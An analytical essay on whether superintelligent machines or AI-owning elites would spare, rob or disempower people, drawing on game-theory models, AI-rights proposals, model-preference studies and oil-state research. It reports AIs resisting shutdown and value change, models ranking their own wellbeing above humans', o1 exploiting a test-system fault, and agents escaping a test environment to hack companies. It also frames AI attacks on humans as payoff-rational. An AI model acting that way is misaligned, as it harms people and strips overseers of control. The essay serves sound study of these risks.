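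Thompson expects machines to be very patient because they have no natural lifespan. But even a machine that expected to last forever could be impatient. If it could earn 20% a year by investing what it stole, its δ would be about 0.83, so it would tax people under the conditions in the first row and rob them under those in the second. A machine that expected a rival to replace it next year would also have little reason to protect the following harvest.

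### When the land is worth more without the people

The third row describes a machine that takes people's land and works it with its own robots. It gets 100 units in the first year and 50 in every later year, compared with 2 a year from taxing the people who lived there. Taking everything yields more in every year, so the machine would not hold back however patient it was. This is true whenever s is greater than T.

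Thompson rules this out by assuming that T is greater than s. He defends the assumption with comparative advantage, suggesting that a superintelligence would have better things to do than produce zinc, such as designing tiny machines or planning interstellar travel. That may be a reason to leave some digging to people, but not to leave them the land if cheap robots could dig more zinc from it. This becomes more likely as machines improve and the value of human work falls.

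Thompson's main conclusion is that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is impatient. This assumes that people are worth more to the machine than the space they occupy. If they are worth less, even a perfectly patient machine would remove them. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient machine that harms people only by accident, through pollution for example, and suggests that they might pay it to be more careful. But it's hard to see what they could offer a machine that needed nothing from them.

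### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the machine has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income from people to protect. If people build up a stock of zinc, the machine will steal all of it. So they produce only what they need to live on, and a machine that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

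The machine will pay in advance if

β ≥ I ÷ E

where E is what it gains by buying zinc, I is what it would gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is a discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If E is 50 and I is 40, β has to be at least 0.8. If the machine finds a better use for its time and I rises to 49, β has to be at least 0.98. If I rises above 50, it won't buy at all.

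People wouldn't need to organise a strike for this to work, because a stockpile would only attract theft. And when the machine does pay, it pays the full price, which it would otherwise do only if governments could punish it. But Thompson leaves out the possibility that the machine forces people to produce, like the armed employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion. Threatening to withhold zinc also wouldn't work against a machine that can mine its own.

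### The patient slave-owner

Thompson briefly considers a machine that enslaves people, which he says would resemble the ruler who taxes. He argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time, so self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty".

Slave owners in the American South inflicted much of their cruelty to get more work out of people, and Thompson's argument does not rule out a machine doing the same. An owner's interest in education is also selective. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, partly for fear that literate slaves could more easily organise a revolt. A machine might likewise teach people only to repair its equipment.

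The argument also doesn't protect people who cost more to keep than they produce, and that could be nearly everybody if machines did all work cheaply. Even a healthy and educated slave can't leave, and in Thompson's calculation, this is a loss only if it reduces her output.

### Would a very rich machine spare a little sunlight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that machines with the resources of the whole solar system would not spare ours merely because they had so much. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes a scenario in which machines surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so the machines would give up that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune that Yudkowsky attributes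 to the French businessman Bernard Arnault is $77, which Arnault won't send you merely because he is rich.

Yudkowsky compares hoping to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to hoping to sell a billionaire a biscuit for $77. The billionaire would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks the sale of sunlight would fail because the superintelligence could almost certainly use that sunlight to make more of what it wanted than we could. Comparative advantage assumes that both sides go on existing and keep what they have. It didn't stop people from sending horses to the glue factory once they had cars, or make it more profitable for Europeans to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

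Yudkowsky argues that a company would regard a machine content with a few solar panels as a failure and build a more ambitious one. His example of persistence is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a security test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another fault in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the target and get the answer. He expects training on harder and harder problems to make models more persistent. But o1 was persisting at a task somebody had set, which is quite different from wanting all the available sunlight.

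In his claim about Arnault, he allows that rich people spend money on things they care about. He says only that their wealth does nothing for us unless they want to help. This seems right, so we can learn very little about how a machine would treat people from the size of its fortune.

### Why strong countries don't invade all the weak ones

A common reply is that the strong often trade with the weak. Billionaires pay their employees far more than $77, and richer, stronger countries buy from Iceland and Costa Rica instead of invading them, though neither has an army. Stronger countries usually choose trade because war destroys things and usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would, not because they are generous.

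This is a good answer to anyone who thinks power alone leads to violence. But much of what makes a small rich country valuable is the work of its people, who would leave or work badly under occupation, so in Thompson's terms s is low. An invader that wanted only the land, and had unlimited workers of its own, would lose much less by invading. Small countries also have allies, and neighbours who would be alarmed if a great power started annexing countries. Colonial history has many examples of what can happen without these protections.

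A better version of the reply is that machines would keep the law because they need it to deal with one another. Machines are likely to vary widely in ability, since the cleverest will probably cost the most to run. If the strongest took everything people owned, those of middling ability might wonder whether they were next. All the machines would benefit from a rule against taking anyone's property, even though people did nothing to enforce it. People could then live on their investments, as pensioners do.

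Machines could respect one another's property but not ours, much as they could leave us out of an agreement to respect one another's rights. But they would have to agree on whom to exclude, and humans are only one possible group. They might decide to take from everyone who owned things and did no work, which would threaten idle machines too. Our property is safest while machines have different goals and can't predict who will be strong later. It would be much less safe if they could coordinate perfectly, or if advanced technology let them tell beforehand that robbing us would have no bad consequences for them.

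### Would rights for machines make people safer?

The law now lets people treat machines as they please and gives the machines no rights against them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes conflict more likely. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from ours. A company that owns such a system has good reason to replace it with one that serves the company better and switch the old one off. The system has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists. Each side then fears that the other will attack first.

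Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs. A human "attack" includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. The threat of punishment doesn't help, because AIs that already expect humans to destroy them have nothing more to lose.

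People who worry about AI suffering have proposed giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make them work nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right raises the payoff of an AI that obeys from 0 to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting the AIs. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right, since humans would gain by violating it.

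Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. Their proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But ordinary contracts would benefit both sides. For example, people might offer computing time in return for a cure for a cancer. Billions of such deals could make staying at peace more valuable than winning a war.

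Suppose we add trade to the table. Each side gains 300 units a year from trade while there is peace, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The trade is worth 3,000 in total to each side, which raises the value of peace to 6,000, while a surprise attack is still worth only 5,000. Neither side then wants to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade removes one reason for war, but peace also requires each side to believe that the other is peaceful.

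Trade also has to stay valuable. If it were worth only 100 units a year, peace would be worth 4,000 and a surprise attack would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein believe people may have something to sell for longer than most expect, because of comparative advantage. They accept that the most powerful systems might need nothing from us and have nothing to fear, and they don't claim the rights would work against those systems.

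One objection is that AIs could use their new rights to become rich and powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights make any difference, they should on balance make AIs less inclined to attack. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. But this advantage holds only in the first of Thompson's cases, in which governments are still strong enough to collect the fine.

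In the table, peace means any outcome without an attack, including one in which AIs lawfully buy up the land and people can no longer afford to eat. Rosa might not be satisfied with that kind of peace if an AI had just outbid her for her farm. Barnett worries that wages could fall below subsistence, which could happen without any violence, and property rights for AIs could make it more likely.

Treating humanity as a single player also hides a problem that Salib and Goldstein describe. A company that shuts down a troublesome AI keeps the benefit, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation, so the company might not gain from peace even if humanity as a whole did. Legislatures could also repeal contract rights as easily as a right not to be deleted, although people would then lose the trade. Salib and Goldstein say that, if a ban were feasible, it might be wise to forbid such AIs until their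 makers can ensure that they are safe. They propose rights as a plan in case people build such AIs anyway.

### Might machines support people because they cared about them?

If people had nothing to sell and no way to fight back, a machine might still look after them because it wanted to. Even a slight concern for each person could be enough, because keeping everyone alive would take relatively little energy. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people would need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

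The machine's concern for people would have to be of the right kind. People like horses, but keep far fewer than they did when horses pulled carts, and decide which ones may breed. A machine that liked human beings in this way might keep only a few thousand attractive ones.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure language models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. One choice was between saving an OpenAI model from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then looked for the set of event scores that best predicted the choices.

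Larger models gave more consistent answers. If a model prefers a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse, it should prefer a kayak to a horse, and the largest models broke this rule less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have real value systems and aren't just repeating pieces of their training data.

To compare lives, they varied the number of people in each description and fitted the curve

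U = a × ln(N) + b

where U is the model's score for saving N lives in a given country, and a and b are numbers that they estimated for that country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same score as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives had the same score as one Japanese life. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. When the researchers compared years of healthy life, it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

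These figures are alarming, but the method can turn a faint preference into an enormous exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a)

where b₁ and b₂ are their values of b. Suppose that b differs by 0.23. If a is 1, so that the model pays a fair amount of attention to the number of lives, the rate is about 1.3 to one. If a is 0.1, so that it hardly notices the number, the same difference gives a rate of ten to one. A rate of ten could therefore come from a model that thinks Americans matter much less, or from one that leans slightly towards Japan and is bad at taking numbers into account. The models also had no way to answer that all lives count equally.

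We also don't know how far such answers predict what a model would do. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models chose the option with their own highest score a little over 60% of the time, far above chance, but nothing was at stake in any of the questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI announced in January 2026 it would retire from ChatGPT, so its exchange rates may not apply to newer systems.

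Even if the figures are accurate, valuing one person a tenth as much as another is very different from not valuing that person at all. A machine with GPT-4o's preferences and the wealth of the solar system could easily keep every American alive. The low score would matter in an emergency, or if the machine preferred to use the resources for something else, such as running copies of itself.

In other results, larger models generally had preferences against gaining power through coercion, though some capable ones were exceptions. Larger models also had stronger preferences against future changes to their values, which would be reassuring only if those values were already good.

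Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's values. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the answers the assembly preferred. The small model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But on open-ended questions, the retrained model chose its own highest-scoring option only 30% of the time, down from 36.6%, so its new values poorly predicted its choices.

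## What keeps governments and companies answerable to people whose work they no longer need?

The machines in the previous section acted for themselves. Suppose instead that AI systems belong to a few companies and governments and always obey them. Humans would still hold all the power, but those who held it might have little reason to care what happened to everyone else.

### The intelligence curse

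Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because educated people in a well-run country produce more for the government to tax. Companies have a similar reason to look after workers who are hard to replace. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) mentions the free meals and laundry at Silicon Valley firms, which might stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

In Drago and Laine's view, powerful organisations care about people because they bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. If machines did all the work, the first reason would disappear. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that used AI, and spending on a child's education would bring no financial return. Parents might still want a human teacher, but Drago and Laine doubt that anybody would have a reason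 to fund the school. A government that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income might also fall behind rival countries that didn't.

The term *intelligence curse* comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people poorly.

Money would also buy more than it does now. An investor today has to find talented people and persuade them to work for him, and the best ones often have plans of their own. Drago and Laine point out that anyone who could afford the computing power could run a copy of a brilliant AI researcher. Rich people would need others less, and gifted people without money would have fewer ways to become powerful.

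The argument probably exaggerates how far public spending depends on a financial return. Governments spend a great deal on pensioners who will never work again, because pensioners vote, workers expect to be old one day, and most people don't want their grandparents to starve. But workers' taxes help to support those pensioners, and no modern government has ruled a country where almost everyone was in a pensioner's position.

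### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose both their deliberate and their unintended influence over large institutions, even if no machine ever tried to seize power. People exert deliberate influence by, for example, voting or boycotting a company. They have unintended influence because institutions can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind because we have never seen a society without it.

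The economic argument is that companies serve people because people have money to spend, which they get mainly from wages. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in their economy. Companies grow and roast coffee, for example, because people with wages want to drink it. If wages disappeared, the money would go to whoever owned the machines, and companies would produce what those owners wanted. Competition would speed this up, since a firm that waited for a person to check every decision would lose customers to one that didn't. Students would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make machines more necessary.

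Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people would become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people would be unable to afford land, energy and food even as the economy boomed.

The argument about culture is that harmful ideologies could escape a limit on their spread. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out eventually, because it needed living people to spread it and their communities lost out to others. Machines that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading such an ideology however badly its human followers were doing. They could also test millions of messages to find the most persuasive, and people would have less time to learn which ones to distrust. AI companions with unlimited patience might be especially influential.

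The state needs its citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. A president who orders troops to fire on protesters has to worry that the troops will refuse, perhaps because they have cousins in the crowd. Automated weapons would remove that worry, and automated surveillance might let the government stop the protest before it began. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might struggle to work out what their rights were.

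Losses in one of these areas could cause losses in the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and weaker regulation then makes it richer still. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If the government pays everyone an income because the jobs have gone, a woman who wants to join a protest would be relying for food on a government that no longer needs her taxes.

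Each step is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong any of these effects would be. They suggest measuring things such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

### Does oil make governments ignore their people?

States that live on oil income provide the closest thing to evidence. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because much of their revenue is rent from a resource rather than tax on their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring each one's reliance on oil as the value of its fuel exports divided by its national income. After controlling for other factors, such as Islam, he found that countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, both in the Middle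 East and elsewhere.

Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so fewer people demand a say in government. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the first two just as easily.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. If a country has had bad courts for centuries, investors might avoid building factories there, leaving oil as most of its exports, and the bad courts might also be why it is a dictatorship. Oil would then go with dictatorship without causing it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by studying how each country changed as its resource income changed, using data going back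 to 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected, leaving eight possible cases of a resource curse.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that most of those years could not reveal a curse. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then gained those profits by nationalising the industry or negotiating better contracts.

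The pattern fits this history. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if the threshold for significant oil is raised to $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's 53 cases had no comparison group. Most of the 53 did become more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

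Andersen and Ross make a good case that oil has helped dictators since about 1980, but the result seems to depend on the method. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy and several statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income.

Even if the effect is real, it isn't inevitable. Norway ranked sixteenth on Ross's list of oil-reliant countries, with fuel exports worth 13% of its national income. It has put its oil money into a public fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so Norway still needs its workers.

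Oil-rich dictators also vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither ruler needed his people's work to bring in that money. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared a revolt.

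### What the oil comparison misses

The studies of oil and democracy are mostly about whether dictatorships become democratic. People in rich democracies worry instead about whether their governments would stop serving them. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This finding is encouraging for a democracy where AI companies are based.

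In other ways AI could be worse than oil. Oil pays for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, so an oil-rich ruler still depends on thousands of people who might turn against him. Oil also eventually runs out or loses its value, which gives governments a reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia has begun to diversify partly for this reason. People can also sometimes leave a badly run oil state for a country that wants workers. If no country wanted workers, few governments would have an economic reason to let these people in.

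The effect of AI profits may also depend on who receives them. They now go to private companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s. If oil became a curse only when governments took control of the profits, we can't assume that AI would have the same effect while companies still keep the profits from it. A government that depended on a few enormous companies for its revenue might listen to them more than to its citizens.

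### Strikes and the workers who are still needed

A strike works because the stoppage costs the employer more than meeting the workers' demands would. If machines could do every job, as in Restrepo's model, a stoppage would cost employers very little. A boycott would also be less effective if the people taking part had little money to spend.

Employees of AI companies still have the kind of power that others might lose. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They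 asked for less than some headlines suggested, such as CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said the industry might have to control the pace of development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each might want everyone to slow down but not want to be the only one that did.

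Companies have good reason to listen to staff they can't easily replace. But the open letter from frontier lab employees was a request to a government, not a strike, and their employers were hardly opposed to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement of support from OpenAI. So the letter doesn't show what the employees could win against their employers' wishes.

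Their position may also weaken. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A walkout would presumably still do both companies serious damage, but it would do much less if the models could lead nearly all the research without supervision.

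Manual workers might keep their power for longer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of policies for the transition to full automation, notes that machines may take longer to replace manual work than cognitive work. Electricians might then still be able to stop the construction of a data centre by striking when a strike by programmers would no longer have any effect.

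### Votes and the jobs that only people may do

People don't need to be economically useful to vote. A retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and people without jobs would have more time for politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents should act through legal entities with human owners. It accepts that AIs might come to control much of the economy, and relies mainly on politics for protection. Drago and Laine also think politics may be one of the careers AI affects least, since most people will probably want human politicians.

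An election matters only if the loser leaves office and officials carry out the winner's decisions. At present, a president who cancelled an election would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers. He would risk much less if he didn't need workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that elections would continue but decide very little. Politicians might rely on AI systems to propose, write and explain laws, until voters were choosing between candidates who approved whatever the systems produced.

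The same could happen to the jobs that the law reserves for people, such as judge or company director. A judge has real power if she reads the case and sometimes rejects the machine's draft, but not if she signs 400 drafts a day, even if the law says that only she can decide. Similarly, the British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't set the taxes. Reserved jobs would also do little for most people if the holders sold their signatures to whoever paid the most. Juries are more promising, because jurors are ordinary citizens chosen at random, and they can refuse to convict.

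### Living on shares, land and compute

People who own capital don't need wages, and their income doesn't depend on a government's generosity. Whether they would keep any influence depends on how much of their income they could afford to save.

Suppose that ordinary people own 10% of a country's capital, which includes land, machines and shares in AI companies, and that a few very rich families own the rest. Nobody earns a wage. All capital earns 12% a year, and the total grows by 10% a year because its owners together consume the other 2%. If ordinary people consume a fraction c of what their capital earns, then after t years

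their share = 10% × ((1 + 0.12 × (1 − c)) ÷ 1.10)ᵗ

The table assumes that the country starts with 1,000 units of capital, so that ordinary people have 100.

| Part of their return that people consume | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years | Consumption in the first year | Consumption after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2 | 235 |
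| Half | 6.9% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 6 | 111 |
| All | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 12 | 12 |

People who consume half their return are about 18 times better off after 50 years, but they own less than a sixth of the share they started with. This is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. Someone who only wanted a comfortable life might not mind, but if the rich families wanted the land under her house for a data centre, they could outbid her far more easily than before.

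To keep their share, people would have to limit their consumption to a sixth of their return. At first they would live on a third as much as the people who consumed half, and they would need about 30 years to catch up. A family that needed all its income for food and rent couldn't do this, whereas rich families could easily save most of theirs.

People could also own the wrong assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to industrialists. Private companies often sell shares only to wealthy or professional investors, so ordinary people might not be able to invest in the most profitable AI firms until much of the growth was over. Owning compute would be safer in this respect, because AI systems need it whichever company succeeds, but chips soon become obsolete.

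Ownership also depends on political protection. A worker whose savings are stolen can go on earning, but someone who lives entirely on shares would have nothing left if they were taken. She would rely on the courts to protect her property, and therefore on a government that might no longer need her support.

### Public funds and taxes on capital

A government could keep ordinary people's share from falling with a small tax on the rich. In the example, people who consume half of their return save 6 units in the first year, but they need to save 10 to keep up with the economy. The rich families earn 108 units that year. A tax of 4 units, or 3.7% of their return, would make up the difference if the government spent it on shares for everyone else.

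A public fund like Norway's could own company shares and use the returns to pay for public services or an equal dividend. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses Julian Le Grand's proposal for *universal basic capital*, which would instead give every citizen a stake of their own. A future government could abolish either one, but taking shares from millions of named owners would probably be harder than cutting an annual payment.

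It is difficult to decide when to introduce such a tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* cites a finding by the economist Uwe Thümmel that governments should subsidise robots while automation is new, and tax them once they become cheap and inequality grows. But *Position* (2026), which supports taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, argues that governments must act before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. Parliaments could satisfy both by passing a law now that sets the tax rate at zero and raises it automatically as labour's share of income falls.

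Drago and Laine doubt that governments will redistribute on a large scale. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes the big reductions of the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. The 3.7% tax would do much less than those events did, since it would only stop inequality from growing. It would also not help people in countries without AI companies to tax, unless richer countries chose to share the money with them.

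### Force

When everything else fails, people can revolt, and soldiers can refuse to stop them. Oman's example suggests that fear of revolt can make a ruler generous even when he doesn't need his people's work. Drago and Laine don't expect this to last. A ruler who bought off his people could return to repression once the danger had passed, and AI systems could help him detect plots early and put down uprisings with cheap drones.

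Automated armies could also make it easier to seize power. A general who plans a coup today needs many officers to go along with it, and any of them might reveal the plan. If software controlled the weapons, ordinary soldiers would no longer have a say, and he might need only the few people who could change the software's instructions. Drago and Laine point out that the same software could block unauthorised orders more reliably than custom does, so they aren't sure whether coups would become more common overall.

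It therefore matters who decides what military AI may do, and here too some workers still have influence. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that nearly a thousand employees had asked the two companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. The letter concerned technology that could make a government safe from its own people. It is also a better test of workers' power than "Pacing the Frontier", because the employees were asking their companies to refuse a powerful customer.

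### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a partly sympathetic critic, accepts that wages would disappear but denies that humanity would lose control of the economy. If machines are property, all the income they produce goes to their owners. Even if AIs earned and kept money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The critic also expects people to keep control of culture because they would still be paying for it. Anyone who fell for a destructive ideology or an addictive app would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well.

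The critic finds it especially hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose power while the machines obeyed them. There are only a few dozen of these people, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. The critic therefore guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite obedient machines is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by machines that don't obey.

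The leaders might still fail to cooperate, perhaps because they couldn't agree on how to divide the benefits, or because each was content to be rich for life and leave the problem to his successors. But if the critic is right, power would end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, according to the notes themselves. This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing.

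According to the notes, handing decisions to machines may not always be bad. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice gets more of what he wants. If AI systems understood people's interests and served them faithfully, refusing their help could be a serious mistake. But the patient can change doctors if the treatment goes badly, and people would need a similar power over the machines that governed them. The critic suggests giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests, which might help if the government had to listen to it.

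Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people who expect to lose their livelihoods may well organise, and governments may change course. People's expectations can matter as much as the machines' abilities, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden break in society that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause before such AI exists.

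He is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility. The employees' letters of 2026 are a small example of people reacting to what they expect, not only to what has already happened. But opposition can fail, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might not manage to coordinate. If companies used their growing wealth to influence both voters and governments, the opposition would have to win in several places at once.

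The critic's notes suggest leaving much of this problem until later, since a gradual change would give people time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. This would be sensible if people kept the same power to respond. But strikes and disobedience by soldiers, which now make it risky to ignore voters, would become less effective as automation advanced. A law that gave everyone shares, or one that limited automated weapons, would probably be easier to pass while most voters still had jobs.
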